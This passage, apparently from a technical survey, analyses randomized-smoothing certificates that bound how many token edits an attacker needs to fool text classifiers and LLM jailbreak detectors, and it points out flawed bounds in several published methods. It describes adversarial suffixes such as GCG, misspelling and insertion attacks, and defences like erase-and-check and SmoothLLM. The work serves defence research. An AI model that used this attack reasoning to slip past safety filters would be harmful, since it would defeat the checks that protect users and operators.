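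In a long text, that is a very small number. For the 20-token request with the uniform kernel, $\beta=0.25$, a vocabulary of 201,088, one changed token and a clean score of 0.987, the split text has some third token at the changed position. That text's probability is therefore at most $1.24\times10^{-6}\times0.75^{19}$, or about five billionths. Knowing that the detector answers yes or no raises the bound of 0.237 by less than this amount. A 99% confidence bound from a million noisy copies lies about 0.0003 below the observed share, which is some 50,000 times as much.

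Masking produces fewer and therefore more probable copies, but the result is similar. If the greedy algorithm breaks ties by packing the copies with the fewest masks first, the copy it splits in this example has nine masks and a probability of about $1.6\times10^{-7}$. Where the fractional masking bound is zero, the 0-1 bound is also zero, because a yes-or-no detector can flag every copy that reveals a changed token and pass the rest.

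### Shortcuts that stop working

Unchanged positions cancel out of the fractional problem, but they matter in the 0-1 problem because they determine which clean scores are reachable. A program that dropped the second token from the example would return 0.6, and the detector that passes "tea rice" would violate that guarantee. Treating a group of tied texts as one indivisible item causes the same error, because a real detector can flag half of the texts in a group.

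Checking one attack of each size is still enough, since a yes-or-no function remains yes-or-no when positions and tokens are relabelled. But the argument that a larger attack always covers the smaller ones does not carry over, because it relied on dropping a position. A defender would therefore have to solve the 0-1 problem for every size up to $d$.

The comparison between kernels can also reverse for yes-or-no classifiers. The proof of that comparison averages a function over additional noise, and the average of zeros and ones is usually a fraction, which a yes-or-no classifier can't output. In the one-token example with a lower bound of 0.5 on the clean score and $\beta=0.6$, the fractional bounds are 0.3 for uniform noise and 0.1 for masking, consistent with the theorem. The 0-1 bounds are 0.4 for uniform noise and 0.6 for masking. The masking bound is higher because the visible word "poison"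 supplies only 0.4 of clean probability, so the detector must flag the mask too.

### Why the clean score must be "at least" the bound

The October 2025 version of the paper required the selected texts to have a total clean probability equal to $p_A$. This is correct if we know the clean score exactly, but a defender knows only a lower confidence bound, and using that bound in the equality can produce a false certificate.

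Suppose there are three noisy texts:

| Text | Clean probability | Attacked probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If the lower confidence bound on the clean score is 0.3, the equality version guarantees an attacked score of 0.5, because only B alone has a clean probability of exactly 0.3. But the true clean score may be higher. A detector that flags only A has a clean score of 0.5 and an attacked score of 0.1, so the certificate is wrong for it even though the confidence bound holds. Requiring a clean score of *at least* 0.3 includes this detector and gives the correct bound of 0.1.

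Actual token noise can cause the same failure. In the one-token text, uniform noise at $\beta=0.1$ keeps "poison" with probability 0.9 and replaces it with each other word with probability 1/30. A detector that flags only "poison" has a clean score of 0.9 and an attacked score of about 0.03. If the defender draws just two noisy copies, the detector flags both 81% of the time, and the 99% Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the clean score is then $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$. A yes-or-no function with a clean score of exactly 0.1 has to flag "tea", "rice" and "soup", so the equality version guarantees an attacked score of about 0.97, although the detector's is about 0.03. Nobody would certify from two samples, but the example shows that the equality version can fail even when the confidence bound is valid.

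Chen and colleagues justify the inequality in the later version by noting that the confidence bound might not be a reachable clean score. If it isn't, the equality problem has no solution, and a program that treats the minimum of an empty set as infinite would certify anything. The example with A, B and C is more worrying because the equality has a solution there and nothing looks wrong.

### Why the fractional bound is safe

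The fractional problem also uses an equality, yet a lower confidence bound does it no harm. Chen and colleagues prove this by scaling. Let $V(p)$ be the fractional bound at clean score $p$, and let $p<p'$. Take the worst-case function $h$ for $p'$ and multiply all its outputs by $p/p'$. They stay between 0 and 1, the clean score drops to $p$, and the attacked score drops to $(p/p')\,V(p')$. The scaled function is a candidate in the problem for $p$, so

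$$V(p)\ \le\ \frac{p}{p'}\,V(p')\ \le\ V(p').$$

The bound computed from an underestimate is therefore never higher than the bound at the true clean score.

In the three-text example, the function that flags only A has a clean score of 0.5 and an attacked score of 0.1. Multiplying its output by 0.6 gives a clean score of 0.3 and an attacked score of 0.06, which is the fractional bound at 0.3. The proof doesn't carry over to yes-or-no functions because an output of 0.6 is neither yes nor no. The inequality in the 0-1 problem restores the property, since raising the required clean score can only remove candidates and so cannot lower the minimum attacked score.

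The first inequality also shows that the guaranteed score falls at least in proportion to the clean score. If the estimate of the clean score is 10% too low, the guaranteed score is at least 10% too low.

### When a yes-or-no verdict is not enough

The 0-1 bound requires a detector that gives a yes-or-no verdict, and always the same verdict for the same noisy text. This excludes detectors that output a harmfulness score, as well as detectors that output only "safe" or "unsafe" but whose verdict depends on random choices.

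The detectors of Chen and colleagues answer in one word, but in the main experiments, a diffusion language model, which generates text by reversing random corruption, first reconstructs each noisy text. In one example, it changed a request to "hack into" a corporate network to "log into" it. If the reconstruction involves sampling, another run on the same noisy text might restore "hack", and the verdict could change. The verdict can also vary if the detector is a language model that samples its answer. In either case, $h(z)$ is the probability of an "unsafe" verdict, which need not be 0 or 1.

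Using the 0-1 bound for such a detector can produce a false certificate. In the one-token example, a detector that flags "tea" and "rice" on three runs out of four still answers yes or no on every run, but it can reach the fractional worst case of 0.5, which is below the 0-1 bound of 0.6.

An operator could remove the randomness by fixing the random seed, the number that determines all of the program's random choices. The same seed must be used for the certificate and for later use. If the operator draws a new seed each time, the seed behaves like one more token that the attacker cannot change. The noisy text and the seed together determine the verdict, so the 0-1 formulation still applies, with each text-seed pair as an item. But there are now far more items, each far less probable, so the bound moves towards the fractional one, as it does when the text gets longer.

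Delattre and colleagues also start from a classifier that outputs 0 or 1, and relax it to the range from 0 to 1 for the proof. Chen and colleagues never use the 0-1 program in their experiments. They computed all their published radii with the grouped fractional solver, so the average radius of 2.02 tokens for the GPT-4o detector does not depend on whether the reconstruction involves sampling.

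## Noise for synonyms, insertions and deletions

The testing argument works for any noise, as long as the certificate uses the true distributions of noisy copies of the clean and attacked texts. Any later processing that depends only on the noisy copy counts as part of the base classifier. A step that also uses the original input is part of the noise kernel and changes the likelihood ratios. Some published certificates for text do not account for this, and others use an average where a worst case is needed.

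### Synonym substitution

A threat model that allows arbitrary word changes is often too broad. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) point out in *RS-Del* that "He loves cat" and "He hates cat" are each one word away from "He likes cat", so a certificate of radius one around "He likes cat" forces a wrong answer on at least one of the other two.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) limits the attacker to substitutions from a table of synonyms. The noise kernel independently replaces each word $x$ with one drawn uniformly from a second list for that word, the perturbation set $P_x$.

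All noisy copies of a text are then equally likely. A copy that both the clean and the attacked text can produce has the likelihood ratio

$$L(z)=\prod_{\text{changed words}}\frac{|P_x|}{|P_{x'}|},$$

where $x'$ is the synonym that replaces $x$. Copies that only the clean text can produce have ratio 0. If $P_x$ and $P_{x'}$ are always the same size, the shared copies have ratio 1, and the optimal test works as it does for masking. Let $o$ be the share of clean copies that the attacked text can also produce, which is the product of $|P_x\cap P_{x'}|/|P_x|$ over the changed words. The bound is

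$$p_{adv}=\max\big(0,\ p_A-(1-o)\big).$$

Ye and colleagues derive this from the optimal-test problem, with no assumption about the classifier.

Attacks of the same size are no longer equivalent, because some synonyms share fewer neighbours with the original word than others. The worst attack is still easy to find when the sets of neighbours have equal sizes. For each word, the attacker picks the synonym with the smallest overlap, then changes the words whose overlaps are smallest. With overlaps of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 and a budget of two words, the attacker changes the first two, so $o = 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ and the score can fall by 0.28.

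With sets of different sizes, the bound becomes $r\,(p_A-1+o)$ when the bracketed term is positive, where $r$ is the likelihood ratio of the shared copies. The worst synonym then depends on the clean score. Suppose a word has ten entries in its perturbation set. Synonym A also has ten and shares eight of them, while synonym B has twenty and shares nine. The bound is $p_A-0.2$ for A and $0.5\,(p_A-0.1)$ for B. At a clean score of 0.9, B is worse (0.40 against 0.70), but at 0.25, A is worse (0.05 against 0.075). Sorting synonyms by overlap therefore doesn't always find the worst one, so a defender would have to search over combinations of synonyms.

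Ye and colleagues avoid the problem by linking words through chains of synonyms. They let $P_x$ be the 100 words most similar to $x$ in the group these links form, or the whole group if it is smaller. A word and its synonym always belong to the same group, so their sets have the same size. If the group has at most 100 words, the two sets are identical, so the substitution doesn't change the noise.

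This helps explain how the method could certify film reviews against an attacker who may replace every word. Even with a perfect clean score, a majority-vote certificate needs $o$ above one half, so if 200 words in a review had less than full overlap, their overlaps would have to average about 99.7%. With BERT, a pretrained language model, the method certified 87.35% of the IMDB reviews tested. An ordinary BERT classifier scored 91% on clean reviews and 20.1% under one attack.

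The size of the perturbation sets strongly affects both clean and certified accuracy. For a smaller convolutional network, sets of up to 20 words gave 88.5% clean accuracy and 65.6% certified accuracy. Sets of up to 100 words raised certified accuracy to 81.2% with almost no loss of clean accuracy, while sets of up to 1,000 lowered both to below 68%.

All these guarantees hold only if the attacker uses only synonyms from the defender's table. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) object in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* that real attackers use larger tables, generate synonyms with a language model or misspell words.

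### Masking a fixed share of the words

Zeng and colleagues' method, RanMASK, allows any replacement. It keeps $k$ of the $N$ words, chosen at random, and masks the rest. If the attacker changes $d$ words, the noise hides all of them with probability

$$1-\Delta=\binom{N-d}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

Those copies have likelihood ratio 1, and all other clean copies have ratio 0. The optimal test therefore gives $\max(0,\,p_A-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ corresponds to the loss of $1-\beta^d$ under independent masking.

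Zeng and colleagues tried to improve on this. Their theorem states that

$$p_{adv}\ge p_A-b\,\Delta,$$

where $b$ is the share of favourable verdicts among the clean copies that show at least one changed word. (They write $\beta$ for this factor, which here is the masking probability.) The theorem is correct. When the attacker changes a word, the detector can lose only the favourable verdicts on copies that show it, and if some of those verdicts were already unfavourable, there is less to lose.

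The value of $b$ depends on which words the attacker changes, so a certificate must use its largest value over all sets of $d$ positions. But Zeng and colleagues estimate its average over random sets. They found this average so close to $p_A$ on AG News, a dataset of news articles, that they used $p_A$ in its place.

This agreement had to hold for any classifier. Every masked copy shows $k$ words, so a random set of $d$ positions has the same probability $\Delta$ of including at least one visible word in each copy. Favourable copies are therefore affected as often as unfavourable ones, which makes the average of $b$ exactly equal to $p_A$. Because the experiment only confirmed this identity, it gave no information about an attacker who picks the most important words.

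A small counterexample shows that the shortcut can issue false certificates. A ten-word text with three words kept has 120 masked copies, and changing one word gives $\Delta=0.3$. Suppose a detector flags all 36 copies that show the first word and 54 of the 84 that hide it. Its clean score is 0.75, and the shortcut gives $0.75-0.75\times0.3=0.525$, enough for a majority vote. If the attacker changes the first word and the detector flags none of the copies that show the replacement, the score falls to 54/120, or 0.45. For this word $b$ is 1, so the correct bound is also 0.45.

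For a text of 50 words with five kept and five changed, the shortcut certifies a majority vote at any clean score above 0.867, while the proven bound requires a score above 0.923. The gap is much wider at the safety threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, where, with a clean score of 0.9, the shortcut would certify 41 changed words out of 50 and the proven bound only 17.

Zeng and colleagues reported certifying more than half of the AG News texts against changes to any five words, and more than half of the film-review sentences in SST-2 against changes to any two. Without a valid bound on $b$, these figures are estimates. In the journal version, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) keep the factor and say it gives a tighter bound. *MaskPure* (2024) uses the same approximation.

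The simpler of two ways to repair the certificate is to set $b=1$. The other is to count, for every set of $d$ positions, the favourable copies that hide the whole set, since an attack on those positions cannot change the verdicts on these copies. This is feasible for short prompts, since a 20-word text has only 1,140 sets of three positions, but a 50-word text has 2.1 million sets of five. The confidence bounds would also have to hold for all sets at once.

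Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, ask the language model to fill in the masks before it classifies the text. At very high masking rates, they delete the masks instead. Neither step affects the proof, because both use only the masked copy. Filling in the masks can raise the clean score, and with $b=1$ the certificate would be valid. But they follow RanMASK's certification procedure, so their certified accuracies depend on the same approximation. With 5% of the words changed, they report gains over RanMASK of 11.5% on SST-2 and 26.3% on AG News. These gains suggest that filling in the masks helps the classifier, but they don't establish how many words an attacker may change.

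### Filling in and filtering the noisy copies

*CluCERT*, by Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), adds several steps to fixed-share masking. A language model first picks the most important words in the input. The method masks some of these, replaces the masked words with synonyms, groups the resulting texts by meaning and counts votes only within the largest group.

The synonym step invalidates the proof, which assumes that the clean and attacked texts give the same copy when the noise masks every changed word. This is true when a language model is given only the masks and the surrounding words, but a synonym lookup needs the word under the mask. "Poison" might become "toxin", while the attacker's "soup" might become "broth". If the two words and their synonyms have nothing in common, the clean and attacked texts can never produce the same copy, and the optimal-test bound is zero after one substitution.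 Overlapping synonym lists, as in the method of Ye and colleagues, could still support a certificate, but only against substitutions from the synonym table.

The bound has a second gap. Wang, Jin and colleagues limit the fall in score to $\gamma\Delta$, where $\gamma$ is the largest possible probability that an attack changes the verdict on a copy that shows a changed word. For a deterministic classifier, this probability is 0 or 1 for any given pair of texts and set of masks, so a single changed verdict makes $\gamma$ equal to 1 and the theorem gives only $p_A-\Delta$. In practice, the procedure replaces $\gamma$ with the clean score, assuming that the verdict is roughly independent of whether the copy shows a changed word. This assumption fails when an attacker targets influential words.

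Filtering the copies raises a separate problem, which would remain even if the synonym step were sound. Suppose a fixed rule keeps a share $s$ of the clean copies and discards the rest, judging each copy on its own. Let $\tilde p$ be the share of favourable verdicts among the copies that remain. An attack can still change a share $\Delta$ of *all* copies, which may be a much larger share of those the filter keeps. For a yes-or-no detector, the correct bound is

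$$\tilde p_{adv}\ge \tilde p-\frac{\Delta}{s}.$$

If the filter keeps half of the copies, $\tilde p=0.9$ and $\Delta=0.3$, the guaranteed score is 0.3. Ignoring the filter would give 0.6 and wrongly certify the majority vote. One valid alternative is to count every discarded copy as an unfavourable vote, both when certifying the classifier and when using it, which makes the filter part of an ordinary yes-or-no classifier.

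CluCERT's clustering keeps or discards each copy depending on the other copies in the batch. The surviving votes are therefore not independent draws from a fixed distribution, although the Clopper-Pearson bound requires them to be. Another filter compares each copy with the original input, so it may behave differently on an attacked text.

The clustering theorem does not close these gaps. It assumes that clustering raises the leading class's probability by at least $\varepsilon$ and lowers every rival's by at least $\varepsilon$, then concludes that the certified radius grows. A certificate would require proof that clustering has this effect and that the effect holds under attack. The conclusion can also fail when $\varepsilon$ is small, because the radius is a whole number and may not change.

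Selecting important words further limits the guarantee. Wang, Jin and colleagues compute the radius for the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text, and a single edit there might change which words the language model selects.

CluCERT's reported average radius on AG News is 3.51 words, compared with 3.38 without clustering and 2.78 for RanMASK. Tests against actual attacks, which don't depend on the proof, do favour CluCERT. On SST-2, for example, TextBugger succeeded in 41.3% of cases against CluCERT and 52.3% against RanMASK.

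### Two schemes for jailbreak defence

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply fixed-share masking to the user's part of a prompt and leave the system instructions and chat template intact. They hide a token by preventing the model from attending to it, so the other tokens keep their positions. They also fine-tune the model on masked prompts so that it still recognizes harmful requests.

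The noise and the likelihood ratios are those of RanMASK. Let $\rho=1-\Delta$ be the probability that all changed tokens are hidden. In the proof, the leading class can lose $1-\rho$ and its rival can gain as much, so the lead must exceed $2(1-\rho)$. However, the theorem and the algorithm require a lead of only $1-2\rho$, which is smaller by 1. With two classes, the theorem's condition reduces to $p_A>\Delta$. This guarantees only that the leading class's score stays above zero under attack, but the algorithm's majority vote requires a score above one half.

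The error has a large effect. If the model sees 70% of the tokens, a single changed token is hidden with probability 0.3, so even a perfect score on the clean text guarantees a score of only 0.3 after one edit. The table compares the radii reported in the test of different masking rates with the largest radii the proof could support for a majority vote.

| Share of tokens kept | Largest radius the proof allows | Reported median radius |
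|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 28 |
| 30% | 1 | 21 |
| 50% | 0 | 15 |
| 70% | 0 | 8 |

For the 70% setting, Cheng and colleagues also report an average radius of 14.6 against GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to find harmful suffixes. Even the condition as printed doesn't allow a radius this large. With 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence, the lower bound on the clean score stays about 0.00007 below 1, so the condition fails at eight changed tokens.

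Their proof also covers only substitutions, although their threat model includes insertions and deletions. The defence may still be useful, since GCG's measured success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing*, presented at ICML in 2026, combines a random selection of tokens with Gaussian noise on their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The certificate depends on both how many tokens change and how far their embeddings move. If one token changes, the selection includes it with probability 0.3, and its embedding moves by one standard deviation of the noise, then the total variation bound allows a loss of 0.3 × 0.38, or about 0.11. Without the Gaussian noise, the bound would allow a loss of 0.3. This advantage shrinks as the attacker chooses replacement tokens with more distant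 embeddings.

The method also handles appended suffixes by padding the end of the prompt with dummy tokens. A suffix then replaces some of the padding, so the insertion becomes substitutions in a text of fixed length. The guarantee applies within that fixed-length threat model. Padding at the end would not help with a token inserted at the front.

### Deletion noise and edit distance

To certify against insertions anywhere in a text, the noise must hide the tokens' original positions. Huang and colleagues delete each token independently with probability $\beta$ and join the remaining tokens. Their certificate uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another.

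Let the clean text $x$ have $N$ tokens and the attacked text $x'$ have $N'$. If $c_x(z)$ is the number of ways to obtain $z$ by deleting tokens from $x$, then

$$P(z)=c_x(z)\,\beta^{N-|z|}(1-\beta)^{|z|},\qquad L(z)=\beta^{N'-N}\,\frac{c_{x'}(z)}{c_x(z)},$$

where $|z|$ is the length of $z$. These counts depend on repeated words and on the exact attack. "No no stop", for instance, can produce the copy "no" in two ways. The copies therefore don't fall into a few groups that are the same for every text, and Huang and colleagues gave up on the optimal test as intractable. Their bound comes from pairing the deletions of the two texts:

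1. **Align the texts.** Find a longest common subsequence, the longest list of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order. Let its length be $\ell$. This leaves $N-\ell$ unmatched tokens in the clean text and $N'-\ell$ in the attacked one.
2. **Pair the deletions.** Take any choice of deletions that removes every unmatched clean token. Pair it with the choice for the attacked text that removes all of that text's unmatched tokens and keeps the same matched ones. Both leave the same noisy text and so get the same verdict. The second choice has $\beta^{N'-N}$ times the probability of the first.
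3. **Bound the shared part of the clean score.** The noise removes every unmatched clean token with probability $\beta^{N-\ell}$. All other cases contribute at most $1-\beta^{N-\ell}$ to the clean score, so the paired cases contribute at least $p_A-1+\beta^{N-\ell}$.
4. **Transfer it to the attacked text.** Multiply by $\beta^{N'-N}$ and count every unpaired attacked copy as unfavourable.

When the bracket is positive, this gives

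$$p_{adv}\ge \beta^{N'-N}\big(p_A-1+\beta^{N-\ell}\big).$$

An inserted token shifts the position of every token after it, but the alignment depends only on token order. Changing "how to poison soup" to "please how to poison soup" therefore leaves all four original tokens matched, and the bound is $\beta p_A$.

Now suppose the attacker makes $s$ substitutions, $i$ insertions and $e$ deletions. At most $s+e$ clean tokens are unmatched, and the length changes by $i-e$, so

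$$p_{adv}\ge\beta^{i-e}\big(p_A-1+\beta^{s+e}\big)=\beta^{-e}\big(\beta^{d}-(1-p_A)\beta^{i}\big),\qquad d=s+i+e.$$

Since $\beta$ is below 1, $\beta^{-e}$ is at least 1 and $\beta^i$ is at most 1. When the bound is positive, it can therefore never be lower than $p_A-1+\beta^d$, its value for $d$ substitutions. This one expression covers every mixture of $d$ edits, and it equals the masking bound for $d$ changed tokens. (Huang and colleagues count edits from the attacked text back to the clean one, so their formulas for deletion cover insertions by the attacker, and vice versa.)

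The table gives the radii for $\beta=0.9$ and a clean score of 0.95.

| Attacker's edits | Bound after $d$ edits | Radius at $\tau=0.5$ | Radius at $\tau=4.6\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertions only | $\beta^d p_A$ | 6 | 94 |
| Deletions only | $1-(1-p_A)/\beta^d$ | 21 | 28 |
| Any mixture | $p_A-1+\beta^d$ | 5 | 28 |

At the low threshold, insertions are much easier to certify than other edits, because the attacked text can still produce every copy that the clean text can. The insertion radius also depends less on the clean score. If that score falls to 0.8, the insertion radius is still 92, while the radius for mixtures falls to 15. The large insertion radius is useful against jailbreak suffixes, provided harmless prompts don't also reach the threshold.

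The bound is valid but loose. For example, if an attacker replaces one token in a text of four identical tokens, with $\beta=0.5$ and a clean score of 0.5, the alignment argument guarantees nothing, while the optimal test guarantees a score of about 0.16. The optimal test can be worked out here because noisy copies of the clean text differ only in how many tokens they contain. The alignment argument gives a weaker bound because it pairs each attacked copy with only one set of deletions when several would give the same text.

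Huang and colleagues tested the method on malware detection, where the tokens are bytes. Deleting 99.5% of each file gave a median certified radius of 137 bytes and an accuracy of 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for the same detector without smoothing. The maximum radius at that deletion rate, reached with a perfect clean score, is 138 bytes. With a decision threshold that favours the malicious class, the median radius for malicious files rose to as much as 582 bytes.

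Deleting each byte with probability 99.5% leaves about 1,250 bytes of a 250,000-byte file. At the same rate, a 20-token prompt would be empty 90% of the time, so prompts need much lower deletion rates, which give much smaller certified radii.

The same group later applied the method to natural language. CERT-ED (2024) uses deletion noise for text classification, and AdaptDel (2025) lets the deletion rate vary with the input, for example with its length. A variable rate complicates step 2 because, if the attack changes the rate, the probability ratio of two paired deletions depends on how many tokens they keep. A single factor $\beta^{N'-N}$ then no longer covers all pairs.

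*Text-CRS* (2023) chooses the noise according to the operation, with random word deletion for deletions and Gaussian noise on embeddings for insertions.

### Guarantees without a clean score

Erase-and-check gives a guarantee against insertions without using random noise. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, which runs a safety filter on the prompt and on the shorter texts left after erasing up to $d$ tokens, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker inserted at most $d$ tokens into a harmful request, one of those texts is the original request. So if the filter flags the original, erase-and-check blocks the attacked version.

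Erase-and-check is the deterministic limit of deletion smoothing as the threshold goes to zero. Under deletion noise, the attacked prompt has some chance of losing exactly the inserted tokens, so its score is positive whenever the filter flags the clean request. That chance may be far too small to detect by sampling, so erase-and-check enumerates the relevant copies instead. The guarantee has no sampling error and depends only on the filter's verdict on the clean request. For insertions, the argument above is a complete proof, although Cheng and colleagues class the method as a heuristic.

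The number of checks depends on where the attacker may insert tokens. For a suffix of up to three tokens, four checks are enough. If the three tokens may be anywhere in a 23-token prompt, there are 2,048 checks, one for each way to erase up to three tokens. A harmless prompt is also blocked if the filter flags any of its shortened versions. Substitutions are harder to cover because erasing the attacker's words doesn't restore the original ones, so the filter would have to flag the request with the replaced words missing.

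SmoothLLM gives a different type of guarantee. It assumes that the attack suffix is $k$-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if at least $k$ of the suffix's characters change, so the calculation needs only the probability that the noise changes that many. Suppose the suffix has 100 characters and the noise changes each with probability 0.1. If $k=5$, a noisy copy defeats the attack with probability 0.976, and a majority vote over ten copies almost always succeeds. If $k=15$, the probability falls to 0.073, and more than half of the ten copies defeat the attack only about once in 40,000 trials.

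The calculation is correct for a given $k$, but $k$ depends on both the attack and the model. An attacker can look for suffixes that still work after more changes. The smoothing certificates in the previous sections do not require an assumption about $k$.

### Counting edits in characters, words or tokens

An attacker who types a prompt edits characters, so a few edits can use up a budget counted in tokens. A tokenizer that stores "poison" as one token might split "p0ison" into "p", "0" and "ison". Changing one character then causes one substitution and two insertions. Every later token also moves two positions, so a certificate for substitutions at fixed positions may not cover the attack.

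Deletion noise does cover such a misspelling, but counts it as three edits. With $\beta=0.9$ and a clean score of 0.95, one such misspelling leaves a guaranteed score of 0.69, and two leave just under 0.50. A majority-vote certificate for five token edits therefore covers one of these misspellings but not two. In the worst case, a tokenizer might split a misspelled 12-letter word into 12 tokens.

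One remedy is to apply the noise to whole words before tokenization. Zeng and colleagues do this, and count "fo0tba1l" as one changed word. Under deletion noise on words, two misspellings count as only two substitutions, and the guaranteed score in the example rises to 0.76. Tokenization is then part of the base classifier, so the proof doesn't depend on it.

Fixed-share masking doesn't cover added or removed spaces. Adding a space inside a word splits it into two words, and removing a space joins two words, so either change shifts the position of all later words. Deletion noise covers these changes, with each added or removed space counting as at most two edits.

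The operator could instead apply the noise to characters, so that every typing error counts as one edit. But at $\beta=0.9$ only one character in ten would remain, and few detectors could recognize a harmful request from that. Huang and colleagues also use larger units for malware, grouping bytes into machine instructions. Each changed instruction then counts as one edit toward the budget, however many of its bytes the attacker alters.

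## From noisy samples to a confidence bound

The knapsack calculation assumes the clean score $p_A$ is known, but the defender knows only that the detector flagged $k$ of $n$ noisy copies. The defender therefore computes a lower confidence bound, $\underline{p_A}$, from these counts and uses it in place of $p_A$.

### A hypothesis test on the count

The Clopper-Pearson bound comes from running a hypothesis test on every possible clean score. Take a candidate value $p$, with the null hypothesis that the clean score is $p$ or lower. If it is exactly $p$, the chance of seeing at least $k$ flagged copies is

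$$\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n,p)\ge k]=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i},$$

and if the clean score is lower, the chance is smaller still. The test rejects $p$ when this chance is at most $\delta$. Since the chance grows with $p$, the test rejects every candidate up to some point and none above it. That point is the bound:

$$\underline{p_A}=\inf\{p:\ \Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n,p)\ge k]>\delta\}$$

Voráček (2024) uses this definition in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* and calls the interval "upper" because it runs from the bound up to 1. The bound can be too high only if the test rejects the true clean score, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

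The detector flagged 9,900 of 10,000 copies, a rate of 0.99. If the clean score were 0.985, a count that high would occur less than once in 100,000 runs, so the test rejects that score. The chance reaches 1% at a clean score of 0.9874, so this is the 99% lower bound. It is about 0.0026 below the observed rate to allow for sampling error.

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, this test is again the most powerful one. For any clean score above $p$, the likelihood ratio of the observed verdicts rises with the number of flagged copies, so a cutoff on the count is also a cutoff on the ratio. The defender actually runs this test, unlike the test of $P$ against $Q$.

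One call to a statistics library computes the bound. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which certifies perceptual hashes (short fingerprints that identify an image), writes the bound as the $\delta$-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n-k+1$, and sets it to zero when $k=0$.

### What "with 99% confidence" covers

The 99% confidence level describes the procedure. Before we sample any noisy copies, the probability that the bound will be at or below the true clean score is at least 99%. After sampling, the bound is either correct or not. Voráček notes that a confidence interval gives no guarantee about an individual estimate once it has been computed.

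This probability has a clear meaning only if the defender fixes the procedure before sampling. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026), which certifies a controller's action sequences, requires the user to fix choices including the event to certify, the noise schedule, the fallback rule and the stopping rule. For a text detector, the defender would fix the prompt, the detector, the kernel, $n$ and $\delta$.

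A single error allowance covers every radius and every attack, because if $\underline{p_A}$ is correct, so is everything computed from it. The guarantee holds even if the attacker sees the certificate and the noisy copies before choosing an edit, because it concerns the average score over all possible noisy copies of the attacked text.

The chance of a false certificate is also at most 1%, because a certificate is false only if the bound is too high and the detector does nearly as badly under attack as the worst-case function. The 1% applies to each prompt separately, so a claim about 50 prompts at once needs a correction. Chen and colleagues state that their 99% confidence holds per input.

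### How sampling caps the radius

If the detector flags every copy, then $k=n$ and the test rejects $p$ whenever $p^n\le\delta$. The bound is therefore

$$\underline{p_A}=\delta^{1/n}\approx 1-\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For a million copies and $\delta=0.01$, this is about $1-4.6\times10^{-6}$. No detector can get a higher bound from that many copies, so none can get a larger radius than this value gives.

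Under masking, certifying a radius of $d$ requires $\beta^d\ge 1-\underline{p_A}+\tau$. At the safety threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, the right-hand side is at least 5.06 × 10⁻⁵ for a million copies. With $\beta=0.1$, the largest possible radius is therefore four tokens, since $\beta^4=10^{-4}$ and $\beta^5=10^{-5}$. With $\beta=0.25$, it is seven. The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes.

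| Copies, all flagged | Distance of the bound from 1 | Largest radius, $\beta=0.1$ | Largest radius, $\beta=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 × 10⁻³ | 2 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 | 7 |
| Clean score known to be 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

With a million copies (last row), the threshold alone sets the cap, so more sampling would not raise it. With 10,000 copies, the cap is one token lower at $\beta=0.1$ and two tokens lower at $\beta=0.25$.

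The uniform kernel has no cap at a clean score of exactly 1, but no finite sample can establish that score. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, it has the same caps as masking at all four sample sizes in the table. Certifying a fifth token at $\beta=0.1$ would require a clean score within about $9\times10^{-10}$ of 1, and establishing that score would take about five billion copies, all flagged.

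These caps limit published results. Chen and colleagues lengthened harmful requests by repeating them, so that the noise would be less likely to hide the harmful content. With masking at $\beta=0.1$, the average radius rose from 1.82 for the original request to 3.70 for two repetitions, then leveled off just under the cap of four, at 3.94 for three repetitions and 3.88 for five.

Most detectors miss some copies, and a small sample then weakens the certificate more. Certifying three changed tokens at $\beta=0.1$ requires a clean score of 0.999046. To reach it, the detector can miss at most two of 10,000 copies or about 880 of a million, a miss rate more than four times as high. When Chen and colleagues recomputed their bounds as if the same shares had come from 10,000 copies, the average masking radius fell from 1.64 to 1.39. Assuming 100,000 copies, a tenth of the number they used, left it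 at 1.64. Their full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs.

Higher confidence requires far fewer extra copies than a higher clean score, because the distance from 1 grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$. Cutting the allowed error from 1% to one in a million triples that distance, but with a million copies the caps remain at four and seven.

### Why the bound is conservative

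Statisticians often call the Clopper-Pearson interval exact because it uses the binomial distribution without approximation. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) defines an "exact coverage" interval as one that contains the true value with probability *at least* $1-\delta$. The actual probability is usually higher, so the word "exact" can mislead.

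As with token noise, the reason is that the data are discrete. A sample of $n$ copies has only $n+1$ possible counts and so only $n+1$ possible bounds. Voráček works through the case of two copies with $\delta=0.05$. The bound is 0 if the detector flags neither copy, 0.025 if it flags one and 0.224 if it flags both. If the true clean score is 0.1, the bound is too high only when the detector flags both copies, which happens 1% of the time, below the permitted 5%. If the true clean score is above 0.224, the bound is never too high.

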